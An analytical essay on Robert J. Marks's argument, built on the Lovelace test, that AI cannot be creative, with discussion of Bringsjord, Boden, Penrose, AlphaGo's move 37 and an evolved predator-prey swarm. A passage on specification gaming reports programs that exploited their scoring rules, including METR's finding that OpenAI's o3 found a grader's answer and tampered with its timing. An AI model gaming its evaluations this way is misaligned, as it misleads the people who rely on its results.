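# Robert J. Marks on creativity, the Lovelace test and whether AI can be original

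## The Lovelace test and how Marks restates it

The Lovelace test is a proposed test of whether a computer program can be creative. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci published it in 2001 as a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who talk with it by text cannot tell it from a human. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must repeatably produce something that its own designer cannot explain. Robert J. Marks II, an American engineer, calls himself a big proponent of the test and uses it to argue that no computer program is creative or ever will be.

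Marks is Distinguished Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Baylor University, a Fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and a former editor-in-chief of its journal on neural networks. In his book *Non-Computable You* (2022), he argues that most of human experience is non-computable, meaning no algorithm could carry it out, however fast the computer. He also directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence at the Discovery Institute, which published the book. The institute is best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that a designing intelligence explains features of living things better than unguided evolution does.

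### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answers

The test takes its name from Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it could carry out any task that people knew how to set it. When Marks quotes her in *Artificial Intelligence Is No More Creative Than a Pencil*, an excerpt from his book, he inserts "only" in square brackets, which limits the engine to such tasks. His addition gives the usual reading of her remark.

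Alan Turing answered her a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which also introduced his own test. He first doubted that people do any better, since a person's original work may simply grow out of what they were taught. To the weaker objection that a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had been careless in working out what they would do. His last answer was to propose writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. He also wanted the word "machine" to cover a device "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors", because they had built it by experiment.

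Neither Marks nor Bringsjord thinks much of Turing's answer. Marks points out that Turing himself admitted the surprises came from human mistakes that could be traced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci called the answer "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. The encyclopedia entry is more favorable to Turing. It notes that people originate something in almost every conversation by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and the 2001 paper leaves open whether a computer could do the same.

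Marks has the stronger argument about surprise, because how surprised someone is depends heavily on how carefully they worked out the result beforehand. The answer about learning is harder to dismiss, because the teacher of a learning machine can fail to understand what it is doing without having made a mistake.

### The three conditions of 2001

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci objected to the Turing test mainly because its structure encourages trickery. Programmers who build systems to pass it, they wrote, know that they are only trying to fool the people at the other end. Marks's favourite illustration is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled a third of its judges in 2014 by posing as a Ukrainian teenager, a persona that excused its poor English and silly answers.

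The remedy was to stop looking at the judge and look at the designer. Marks, in *Machines with Minds?*, another excerpt from his book, gives the formal definition in a note. An artificial agent A, the work of a designer H, passes if and only if:

1. A outputs o;
2. A's outputting o is no fluke of the hardware and results from processes that A can repeat;
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

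The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the explanation condition more fully, requiring that H fail to explain o "by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge-base and core functions". Bringsjord illustrated the idea in a 2020 interview with Marks, published as *Thinking Machines?* by Mind Matters, the Bradley Center's news site. If a programmer types a sonnet into a chatbot and the chatbot prints it when the conversation calls for one, the chatbot fails because the programmer knows exactly where the sonnet came from. A machine would pass if it kept producing highly creative work and its developers had no idea how.

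That gloss adds a standard of quality, but the definition's three conditions don't require o to be any good. A program that repeatably printed gibberish, for reasons its designer could not work out, would meet the conditions as written, and only Bringsjord's reference to highly creative work excludes it.

### Beyond intent and beyond explanation

Marks adds the programmer's intent when he restates the test, though his version looks like a paraphrase. Intent is not in any of the three conditions. In an October 2025 episode of his podcast, Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Definitively Proving Creativity in AI*, he credited Bringsjord with the view that computers will be creative when their output is "beyond the explanation or intent of the original programmer". Vice also brought in intent when it described a pass as an output that the machine "was not engineered to produce". The podcast's written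 summary, Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI*, likewise refers to something the programmer "did not intend or foresee".

An output can meet either criterion without meeting the other. The 2001 paper gives an example of one that is unintended but explicable, which tra38 (2015) quotes at length in *The Lovelace Test Responds*, a post on a personal blog. A robot on a Toyota assembly line attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper by mistake, and some designers see the result as the start of a new kind of vehicle, half sedan and half sport utility. If a bug caused the mistake, an engineer can find the faulty code and explain how the tyre got there. If the cause was a hardware fluke, the robot also fails on repeatability. Bringsjord and his co-authors gave the robot no credit for the new car.

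An output can be intended but inexplicable. For example, when a neural network keeps a self-driving car in its lane, the car is doing what the engineers wanted, but they may be unable to explain how the numbers inside the network led to a particular turn of the wheel.

So it matters how the "or" in Marks's version is read. If going beyond either intent or explanation is enough, the robot with the bug is creative, which Marks is unlikely to want. If a machine must go beyond both, his test is stricter than Bringsjord's. In practice, Marks relies almost entirely on intent. He writes that "anything outside of what code was programmed to do" would pass, and his example is AlphaGo, a program built to play the board game Go, beating every opponent at Parcheesi without having been programmed for it. This would count whether or not anyone could explain it.

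In 2020 Marks put a similar example to Bringsjord, suggesting that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play checkers without additional programming. Bringsjord agreed that this would be problem-solving creativity but denied that it was "genuine origination", according to Mind Matters' second *Thinking Machines?* transcript. Bringsjord, who invented the test, and Marks, its chief advocate in these exchanges, therefore disagree about what would count as passing it.

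"Intent" is also ambiguous. A programmer can intend a particular output, or intend only the task, which is for the program to do a certain kind of job well. AlphaGo's programmers intended it to play Go, but they did not anticipate the unconventional move that made its 2016 match famous. Marks holds that a machine fails the test if its programmers intended the task, even if they did not anticipate the output.

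### Neural networks as black boxes

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts these settings during training, but they do not choose the values. The finished network is a black box, because anyone can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can follow how it gets from one to the other. Since its outputs are repeatable and its designers cannot explain them, a neural network passes the Lovelace test rather easily if the 2001 wording is read literally.

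Bringsjord anticipated the objection in the 2020 interview. He supposed that developers would remind him that he had criticised their systems for being black boxes, and would conclude that the systems met his criterion. He thought this "to some degree, dishonest". In the Mind Matters transcript, he replied that we know the function a network learns, meaning the rule that pairs each input with the right output, even though we may not know how the system came to approximate it. In Go, that function pairs each position with the best move, and a simple search algorithm could compute it, given enough time and energy. He described keeping a car in its lane as "extremely simple" too.

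This is a reasonable argument that Go does not require creativity, but it is a weaker defence of the definition, because the explanation condition concerns how A produced o. Knowing that an impossibly long search would find perfect play does not explain how AlphaGo chose a given move. Bringsjord has in effect added a fourth condition, that the task must be one for which people have no algorithm.

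He also named such a task when he discussed Flannery O'Connor's novel *The Violent Bear It Away*. He said we cannot claim that an algorithm could produce sentences like hers, even in theory, "because we don't have the algorithm". This argument relies on present ignorance and gives no reason to think such an algorithm is impossible. It also means that his reply to the black-box objection doesn't cover fiction. A network that wrote a novel of O'Connor's quality would be a black box performing a task whose function nobody can write down, so it would meet the three original conditions and the added one.

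Predicting the next word is how trainers score a text-writing network, so it does not show that the network learns something simple, as a defender of the reply might claim. The rules of Go determine the best move, but no comparable rules determine which word a good novelist would choose next. Bringsjord seems ready to accept the consequence. Asked what would convince him that a machine had passed, he chose a novel "of the right type", provided he could first verify that the machine had no stored novel and no stored passages from an author he might fail to recognise (his example was Proust).

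He has also said that the test needs updating for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In Mind Matters' first transcript, he proposes replacing the developers with an "ideal observer" who fully understands everything that went into the system. If even this observer could not explain the output, he says, we would be dealing with "something truly astonishing".

How much the proposal helps depends on what total command includes. If the observer can follow every arithmetical step, no digital program will be baffling, so none can pass. But an observer limited to explanations a human could understand will be baffled by networks that already exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint about the original wording, which doesn't specify the level of explanation. No one can explain in complete detail why a long program printed 3.16 rather than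 3.17. If a sketch is enough (the computer took the input, processed it and gave an answer), a similar sketch can be given for people, and then neither humans nor machines count as creative. Bringsjord himself says neuroscientists have no idea how John Updike's brain produced a page of *The Witches of Eastwick*, which makes the novelist as opaque as the network to the people who study them.

In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Mark Riedl (2014) of the Georgia Institute of Technology reported the criticism that the original test is unbeatable, since anyone able to build a system could explain its output given enough time. He proposed a replacement in which a human evaluator names a type of work and a set of constraints, such as a story with an alien abduction and a talking cat. The machine passes if the result satisfies the evaluator and a referee agrees that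 the request was realistic for an average person.

### Mappouras's objections and his alternative

Marks acknowledges that the test is difficult to apply to large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Mind Matters reports that at the start of the October 2025 conversation, he conceded that a user may think an output is creative and beyond what anyone intended, but could only establish this by searching all the training material for it. His guest, the AI researcher Georgios Mappouras, pressed the point. Nobody can check all that data, and even a complete search would leave open how much related material amounts to an explanation. In the old story, Newton saw an apple fall and drew from it the idea that objects attract each other. The Lovelace test does not specify how much a machine could have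 read about falling objects before we said that the idea was already in its data.

Mappouras also objected that a designer who sets out to build a creative machine and succeeds should not be surprised when it creates something. Marks replied that surprise is different from creativity. He said his own programs often surprise him, for instance after searching a billion possibilities, and he can usually go back and find out why. Mappouras agreed, but argued that a designer who knew how to build creativity could also explain what the machine produced, so the machine would fail the test because the design had worked. Marks then asked how anyone would design an AI to be creative, and said he had no idea.

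The question is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. Mappouras asked whether a machine could be both creative and understood, and the 2001 definition rules that out, whatever engineers manage to build. Marks's version is, if anything, more vulnerable to the objection. If AlphaGo fails the test because its designers intended it to play Go, then a machine whose designers intended it to be creative would fail no matter what it made.

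The alternative that Mappouras (2025), in *Turing Test 2.0*, proposes does without the designer's state of mind. He divides the information in a system into functional information, F, which the system can use to do something, and non-functional information, N, which it holds without being able to use. General intelligence, on his definition, is the ability to turn some of N into new functional information. His model case is Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher. The intercepted messages had always contained recurring phrases such as names and weather reports, but these became useful only when Turing saw that targeting them would shorten the decoding. To test a machine, one picks a task that requires some information i, subject to three rules:

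- i lies within N;
- i shares nothing with F;
- the machine receives no outside information during the test except whether each attempt passed or failed.

A machine crosses the threshold once it performs the task consistently. It needs no other success, and failing the task does not prove that it lacks general intelligence.

Mappouras tried this on four models of early 2025: GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4. All four could describe where the hands of a clock point at half past six, but none could reliably draw it. Most of the pictures showed the hands near ten and two, as in most clock photographs online. Only ChatGPT, after prompting and correction, sometimes drew a clock with a single hand pointing at six. These results have little bearing on later models, and Mappouras concedes that a better balance of training images could fix the problem without making the models any more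 intelligent.

The requirement that i share nothing with F has a deeper problem. He could not inspect the training data, so he inferred from the rarity of such pictures on the web that the models had not learned to draw them. His objection to the Lovelace test applies here too. To get around it, he suggests training a model on one discipline up to a past date, such as music up to about 1800, and seeing whether it arrives at a later genre. He told Marks that it would be very hard to keep later material from getting in, even by accident.

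His most demanding proposal is to train each generation of a model only on the previous generation's output, and to look for a task that a later generation can do but the first could not. Similar published experiments have ended in model collapse, in which the models' output steadily gets worse. But human generations do not face that restriction, because they learn from observing the world as well as from their teachers, as Newton did when he saw an apple fall.

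Still, a machine could meet the criterion even if its designer understood every step, which is one clear advantage over both versions of the Lovelace test. Marks raised no objection to the criterion in the Mind Matters conversation. He took new functionality to be the "flash of genius" that all such tests are meant to detect, and he counted model collapse as evidence, though not proof, that AI cannot create. He did not think computers would ever do what Newton did. Mappouras had said only that he saw no path to it, and Marks granted that this was putting the matter "more safely".

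## Marks's argument that the credit belongs to the programmer

Marks knows of no program that has passed the test, and he has a general argument for why none should. He never numbers its steps, but they all appear in his book and articles:

1. A program is creative only if it originates something beyond its programmer's intent or explanation.
2. Programs do only what people wrote or trained them to do.
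3. When a result is surprising, the program has picked it from a set of options that the programmer chose.
4. The credit therefore belongs to the programmer, and AI is "no more creative than a pencil".

Marks compares a program to a pencil, which gets no credit for what people write with it. In *Non-Computable You*, he also argues that a programmer with unlimited time could carry out the program by hand with pencil and paper, and he takes this to show that "all creativity comes from the programmer". The programmer could do this, but so could a clerk who knew nothing about the problem, and the result might be an answer the programmer had never thought of. Working by hand shows that each step is mechanical, but it doesn't settle who had the idea. The pencil comparison also fits search programs poorly, because an engineer who switches search programs may get a different design, whereas a novelist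 who switches pencils writes the same novel.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Marks is right that "creativity" is a fuzzy term and that people should define it before arguing over it. His own definition mentions a programmer, however, so it gives no way of telling whether a person is creative. Margaret Boden, a British pioneer of cognitive science, offered a definition in *The Creative Mind* (1990) that covers people and machines alike. For her, a creative idea is new, surprising and valuable, and there are three ways to reach one:

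- **Combination** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image or an analogy does.
- **Exploration** keeps to an established style or set of rules and turns up possibilities that nobody had noticed.
- **Transformation** changes one of the rules, which makes room for ideas that the old rules excluded.

A search program explores in Boden's sense. Marks's 2020 article *Should AI Hold Patents?* discusses an example, an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip stuck in a wine cork. Its designers suspected that a length of wire would work if they could find the right bends. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the designs that score well, and a simulator scored each wire. Marks writes that the AI had "absolutely no role in the creativity of the final design", because a programmer had the idea of searching through bent wires. On Boden's account, both that idea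 and the discovery of the shape can be creative, and crediting one does not reduce the credit due to the other. She did not claim that a computer could *really* be creative, which she regarded as a philosophical question that no program's performance would settle.

Marks could reply that only transformation counts as creativity. He writes in *Non-Computable You* that AI trained on examples can only "mimic and interpolate among accumulated inputs", while creative people reject accepted beliefs. Einstein gave up the ether, the medium that physicists thought light needed. Barry Marshall infected himself with bacteria to show that they cause ulcers.

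His other examples don't fit this restriction. As a schoolboy, Carl Friedrich Gauss added the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing those that make 100 (1 and 99, 2 and 98, and so on). He broke no rule of arithmetic, so this was exploration. Archimedes, who supposedly worked out how to measure a crown's volume when he saw his bath overflow, combined two things he already knew about. If both men were creative, Marks needs another reason to deny that a program that explores or combines is creative.

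Marks considers whether Archimedes' brain had merely matched a problem to an experience. He answers, following the philosopher Jay Richards, that people would soon run out of ideas to match. But a thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and every useful combination adds another idea, so people would not soon run out.

A sceptic could make a stronger case from Delacroix's (2021) *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, which builds partly on Boden's work. Delacroix separates operational autonomy, which a pupil has after mastering long division, from creative autonomy, the ability to question and change the rules one has received. She thinks the machines of the time lacked the powers of interpretation that creative autonomy requires. Her condition is demanding, but it applies to people too, and applying it doesn't require knowing what a programmer had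 in mind.

### Intending the output and intending the task

The claim that programs do only what people wrote or trained them to do is strong when the programmer had the specific output in mind, as with the sonnet typed into a chatbot. But these cases are only a small part of what Marks wants to rule out.

For the rest, Marks argues that the programmer intended the task. "Basically, computers do what they're trained to do," he told Bringsjord in the 2020 Mind Matters interview. Bringsjord agreed, adding that engineers plan the setup for machine learning so carefully that it "precludes creativity".

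Put this way, the argument is very hard to refute, because a critic can always describe the task more broadly. In *Cannot Compute* (2023), an article in the magazine Salvo, Marks noted that AlphaGo could not explain how to play Go, or even tell the time, unless its programmers wrote code for such questions. Chatbots can explain Go even though nobody wrote code for that question. Marks can reply that their makers trained them to answer questions. That is true, but he could say the same of any answer they gave, because a task that broad leaves little a chatbot could do outside it.

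Marks does say what would change his mind, but his examples make the difficulty worse. In *Machines with Minds?* he writes that his own simulated swarm would have passed the Lovelace test if the prey had started killing their predators, but that this will never happen because the code gives the prey no ability to kill. A computer could do what its code rules out only through a hardware fault, which the test excludes.

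A program can do what its code allows without achieving what its maker wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects cases from the history of simulated evolution. In the 1990s Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast, hoping that they would evolve ways of walking. Some instead became tall and stiff and gained speed by falling over. Another program, meant to repair a faulty sorting routine, made the routine return an empty list, which scored perfectly because no item was out of order. A third played a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board and won by placing its marks so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. Newer systems also do this. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a faster program, had found the grader's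 own answer and interfered with the timing.

Sims wanted the creatures to walk, so he intended neither the falling creatures nor the task they performed. If intent is what matters, they pass Marks's version of the test. Marks could instead credit the programmer with whatever the code permitted, but then nothing could pass. He could also reply that the careless scoring rule was a mistake, since he says in the book that surprises can come from a programmer's mistake. That explains why the trick worked, but it doesn't give Sims the credit for thinking of it. Most of these tricks are unimpressive, and Bringsjord would fail them because the researchers could explain them afterwards. They are a problem for Marks only because he treats the programmer's intention and the program's instructions as the same thing.

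### Who chose the options?

Marks is most persuasive when he discusses search. He writes in *Should AI Hold Patents?* that a program may look through trillions of possibilities, "but the structure of the search and the source of the data" are the programmer's choice. Mind Matters quotes him as saying of surprising results that "it has all been placed there in the computer program".

Choosing a set of options is different from choosing one of them, though. A programmer could have a computer search all of the roughly 10^1431 thousand-character texts that can be made from 26 letters and a space. Apart from punctuation, these include the opening of every possible English novel, but the programmer would not have written any of those openings. How much credit the programmer deserves depends on how far the choice of options narrowed the problem. The antenna's designers narrowed it considerably by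 choosing bent wire, but they ran the search because they could not work out the bends themselves.

In 2009 Marks and William Dembski, a mathematician and leading advocate of intelligent design, proposed a way to measure such help. They defined the "active information" of a search as log₂(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the chance that a blind search succeeds and *q* is the chance that the program does. A program that raises the chance from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2 has nine bits of active information. They attribute such gains to knowledge that the programmer put in. But the formula measures only how much better than chance the search does, not where the improvement came from, and a program can also improve through practice.

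Genes, parents, teachers and culture also shape what a person can think of, much as programmers and training data shape what a program can produce. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, used this comparison when the US patent office asked for comments on AI inventions in 2019. He wrote that an inventor's teachers, mentors and parents do not count as inventors unless they contributed directly to the conception of the specific invention. Turing took a similar view in a 1951 broadcast, which Delacroix quotes. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that "the machine had originated something", and he rejected the idea that the originality lay entirely with its makers.

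The comparison is imperfect because genes have no intentions, but teachers do. A composition teacher wants her pupils to write original music. If work that fulfilled someone else's intention could not be creative, a pupil who wrote original music would not be creative, and the teacher would deserve the credit. Marks himself grants that human creativity builds on earlier achievements. He also quotes Gauss attributing the solution of a hard problem to "the grace of the Lord", and still counts the insight as human creativity.

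Marks replies that people add something their upbringing did not supply and no program could supply. His argument about credit therefore depends on a second argument, about what algorithms can do.

### From "has not" to "never"

Without that second argument, Marks could claim at most that no program has been creative so far. But *Should AI Hold Patents?* ends by declaring that AI has never had a flash of genius and never will. In a letter offering talks to an engineering society, Marks (2026) repeated that AI will never be creative, and compared this to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge. He has sometimes sounded less certain. In Mind Matters' *Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable* (2021), an interview with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, he said it would be interesting to see whether AI did anything creative in the future.

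His evidence about people consists mostly of stories of sudden insight, which fill much of a chapter in *Non-Computable You*. Gauss and the inventor Nikola Tesla compared their moments of discovery to a flash of lightning. The physicist Roger Penrose had the root of an important idea about black holes while waiting to cross a road. Paul McCartney woke with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head and spent about a month asking people whether they had heard it before. Marks also points out that American patent law once required a "flash of genius", after a Supreme Court decision in 1941. Congress dropped that requirement in 1952, and how someone arrives at an invention no longer affects whether it deserves a patent.

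The stories show that people often cannot trace how they got an idea. They would have the same impression if an algorithm had produced the idea outside their awareness. Marks notes that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard attributed such flashes to subconscious activity, but Marks does not say why that activity could not be algorithmic. Gauss could not name the "conducting thread" between what he already knew and the solution, and engineers often cannot explain a neural network's output either.

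The mathematical part of the case begins with the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and programmers would like a checker that could correctly predict which any given program will do. Turing proved in the 1930s that no such checker can exist. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program in either case, because the program would stop if the prediction was "runs forever" and run forever if the prediction was "stops".

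Marks argues that if creativity is not algorithmic, no future computer will have it, however fast. In Salvo, he cites the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a simple machine Turing described can carry out any algorithm, even if slowly.

In the book Marks calls creativity "by definition non-algorithmic", which assumes what he needs to show. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark in the interview *There's One Thing Only Humans Can Do* that creativity is "probably the most testable" of the human abilities that code can't reproduce, since a definition that already excludes algorithms leaves nothing for a test to discover.

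The main objection is that the existence of uncomputable problems does not show that people can solve them. Turing's result rules out a single method for telling whether an arbitrary program will halt, and people don't have one either. People can settle particular cases, sometimes with great effort. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which showed that a program searching for a counterexample would never halt. Programs can settle particular cases too.

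The halting problem also doesn't put any particular creative work out of a computer's reach. A novel is a finite string of characters, and some program prints it. Marks himself says that mathematical proofs follow step-by-step procedures. A computer can list every possible proof in a formal system, a procedure that Turing used in his own reasoning, as an article in Scientific American explains. Given enough time, it would reach any theorem the system can prove. This would be a hopeless way to do mathematics, but it means that if computers lack something people have, it must be in how people find proofs rather than in the proofs themselves.

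William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, makes the general point in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), a draft for a debate book in which Bringsjord was to take the other side. He argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of thinking uncomputable, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance that Turing's has. The lack of such a proof also undermines Marks's comparison with trisecting an angle, which mathematicians have proved impossible. Rapaport shows only that the case against machine thought is unproved, which leaves open whether all human thought is computable.

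Marks's best reply comes from Penrose, whose book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) Marks says influenced him greatly. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician who understands the rules can see that this statement is true, so her understanding must go beyond them. He thought the same would hold for any other set of rules proposed as a description of her mind, so no algorithm could do everything she can.

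Penrose's argument is weakest where it assumes that the mathematician knows the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. She can see that the statement is true only if she knows this. If her brain ran on rules too complicated for her to check, she could not know that they were consistent, and she would have the same limitation as the machine. A computer can prove the conditional version, that *if* the rules are consistent then the statement is true. Penrose needs people to have a reliable grasp of their own consistency, and the history of mistaken proofs gives reason to doubt that they do.

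Chaitin gave Marks a different reason for doubting that anyone could program creativity. In the Mind Matters interview, he said that once you know how to do something, "it's not creative anymore". In his view, writing a program for it makes the work mechanical, and the frontier of creativity moves further on. Chaitin still hoped for a mathematical theory that would prove theorems about creativity without giving a procedure for being creative. He compared this to proving that most numbers are random without being able to identify one that certainly is.

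Chaitin's paradox is about methods that people know, so it would not cover a network that learned to do something creative by a method nobody could state. A frontier that moves whenever someone writes a better program marks the limit of what people currently know how to automate, not the limit of what algorithms can do.

Even if Penrose were right, "never" would apply only to machines that run algorithms. He looked for the non-computable element in quantum effects inside brain cells. When Chaitin asked him whether he believed people had a "divine spark" that computers lacked, he answered "Not at all". If the brain does use such physics, engineers might one day build a device that uses it too. In a 2016 talk, Marks reportedly left open whether non-algorithmic machines are possible.

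## AlphaGo's surprising move and the self-sacrificing swarm

Marks illustrates his argument with two programs that surprised the people who built them. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. A few years earlier, a simulated swarm that Marks had helped to evolve began sacrificing its members one at a time. He accepts that both results were surprising but denies that either was creative.

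### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. With about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns, a game can go in roughly 10^360 ways, too many for any computer to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo narrowed the search. It describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. DeepMind strengthened that version before the match with Lee.

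The team first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict what a strong human would play. It picked the human's actual move 57% of the time in positions not used in training. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the copy's moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. Without any further human examples, the copy eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games.

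Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it mostly memorised the results, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on familiar ones. The team solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the self-trained network had played against itself.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with a tree search, which looks ahead along many possible continuations. Before each move it repeated three steps over and over:

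1. Follow the most promising moves from the current position until the search reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. Estimate who is winning there, by averaging the network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end.
3. Use that estimate to update the average result of every move along the path.

When the search stopped, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often.

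At each step the search followed the most promising move, meaning the one with the highest value of *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the move's average result so far and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). *P* is the first network's estimate of how likely a human is to play the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose a conventional move has a *P* of 30% and an odd one has a *P* of 0.01%. At the start, the conventional move's bonus is 3,000 times as large, and the search has to try that move 2,999 times before the two bonuses are equal. The search therefore tries the odd move late, and keeps trying it only if its results are good.

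The figure of 0.01% is correct for move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo and Lee played on 10 March 2016. A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a person choosing it. Bailey pointed out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's average result must have been very high to make up for such a low probability. Michael Redmond, an American professional and one of the live commentators, at first thought that someone had relayed the move wrongly. Google's report on the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), credited the program with "a number of creative moves" in that game.

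Marks disagrees. He writes that Go has fixed rules and a setting that never changes, and that AlphaGo did what it was trained to do, applying what it had learned within those limits. Brendan Dixon, writing for Mind Matters, added that the program showed no more creative insight in its famous move than in its ordinary ones. He is right that the same calculation produced both kinds of move. But a shared mechanism doesn't make the results equally ordinary, since a mathematician uses the same brain for her tax return and her best theorem.

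Stronger Go programs now rate Move 37 as a good move but not the only good one, and it did not decide the game. It still poses a problem for Marks's claim that AI trained on examples can only imitate them and fill in the gaps between them. The human examples counted heavily against the move, but AlphaGo played it because its own look-ahead, guided by games it had played against itself, outweighed them.

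### Bullies and dweebs

The swarm is a better case for Marks, partly because he knows exactly how it worked. He writes that the Office of Naval Research contracted him and Ben Thompson, of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory, to evolve swarm behaviour. Ewert, Marks and colleagues (2013) give the technical account in *Evolutionary Inversion of Swarm Emergence Using Disjunctive Combs Control*, which credits a grant from the National Science Foundation.

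Swarms often show emergent behaviour, a pattern that arises from simple rules although no rule states it. For example, simulated termites wander at random, pick up a wood chip when they bump into one, and drop it when they bump into another. The chips end up in piles. Running the simulation shows what a given set of rules leads to. Finding rules that produce a desired result is much harder, and Marks and Thompson wanted to solve this problem.

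In their game, predators called bullies chase prey called dweebs around a closed square, and a dweeb dies when a bully touches it. Each dweeb senses its distance to the nearest dweeb, the nearest bully and the centre of the square, and moves towards or away from each. For each combination of distance and movement, three numbers set how strongly the distance affects the movement, so a complete strategy consists of 27 numbers, and every dweeb follows the same strategy.

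A computer searched for good values of these numbers. It kept 80 candidate strategies at a time, ran each one 20 times to average out luck, and then shifted the candidates towards the best values found so far. A strategy's score was the number of living dweebs, added up over 2,000 time steps. If one dweeb kept the bullies busy for 100 steps while 20 others stayed safe, the swarm earned 2,100 points. (In his book, Marks describes the goal more simply, as the time until the last dweeb dies.)

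The winning strategy looked like self-sacrifice. One dweeb led all the bullies around the room while the rest huddled in a corner, apparently shaking with fear. When the bullies caught it, the others scattered as if in panic until another dweeb drew the bullies away, and the cycle repeated.

Much of this comes from how the programmers set up the bullies. In this version of the game, a bully ran fast towards a distant dweeb but slowed down as it got close, so a dweeb could stay just ahead of it for a long time. When the programmers made the bullies' speed constant, the dweebs gathered in the centre instead, and the sacrifices were less dramatic. No dweeb was assigned to sacrifice itself, and none could sense how many others were alive. Marks warns against reading emotions into the scene. He explains that the trembling dweebs were making rapid adjustments to stay as far as possible from the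 nearest bully. The simulation also added a little random movement at every step. In a companion paper, *Unexpected emergent behaviors from elementary swarms*, Roach, Ewert and colleagues (2013) found that randomness in the dweebs' motion was essential for keeping them alive longer.

Marks calls the sacrifice "a complete surprise" and agrees that it was not explicitly written into the code. He says it was not creative, because the programmers had told the computer to sort through strategies and pick the one that kept the swarm alive longest, which it did. The 2013 paper describes the same arrangement in words that help his case less: "The swarm is instructed what to do but not how to do it." The search found the method using the goal and options the programmers had supplied.

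Marks has a stronger reason to deny that the swarm was creative. Marks, Dembski and Ewert (2017), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics*, say that the swarm's behaviour was surprising but that its programmers could explain it afterwards by examining the code. Ewert and colleagues had chosen their method of control partly because its rules are easier to read than a neural network's. The swarm therefore fails the 2001 definition whatever anyone intended. Nobody can explain move 37 in this way by examining AlphaGo's networks. Marks's case against AlphaGo therefore depends on intent alone, unless one accepts Bringsjord's reply that Go is too simple a task to count.

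Marks and Dembski's "active information" is meant to measure what a programmer contributes to a search. It is the base-2 logarithm of the program's improvement over a blind search. *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) sets out the measure and gives the example of a five-digit combination lock. If a thief learns that every digit is even, the possible combinations fall from 100,000 to 3,125. Each guess is then 32 times as likely to work, so the tip is worth log₂ 32, or five bits. The 2017 book uses the measure to argue that two well-known simulations of evolution, Avida and EV, succeeded only because of information their programmers had put in, and it lists them as failures of the Lovelace test. The mathematician Olle Häggström had objected in *Uniform Distribution Is a Model Assumption* (2007) that treating every possibility as equally likely is not a neutral starting point and needs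 its own justification. AlphaGo raises a further difficulty because nobody gave its self-trained network a tip like the thief's about which moves were better. The network overtook the original by playing.

### What Marks would accept

The 2017 book set a high standard for machine creativity. Its examples were a great novel and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers that AI helped to prove in November 2026), provided that the machine's maker had not set up "all the dominoes". Marks's later examples are much more modest. He would have accepted dweebs that kill bullies, an AlphaGo that could play checkers or Parcheesi (a simple race game played with dice), or trash talk aimed at Lee Sedol.

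The program's design makes the killer dweebs impossible. A dweeb's 27 numbers affect only how it moves, and when a dweeb meets a bully, the program removes the dweeb. The search could have produced dweebs that charged at bullies, but these would only have died sooner.

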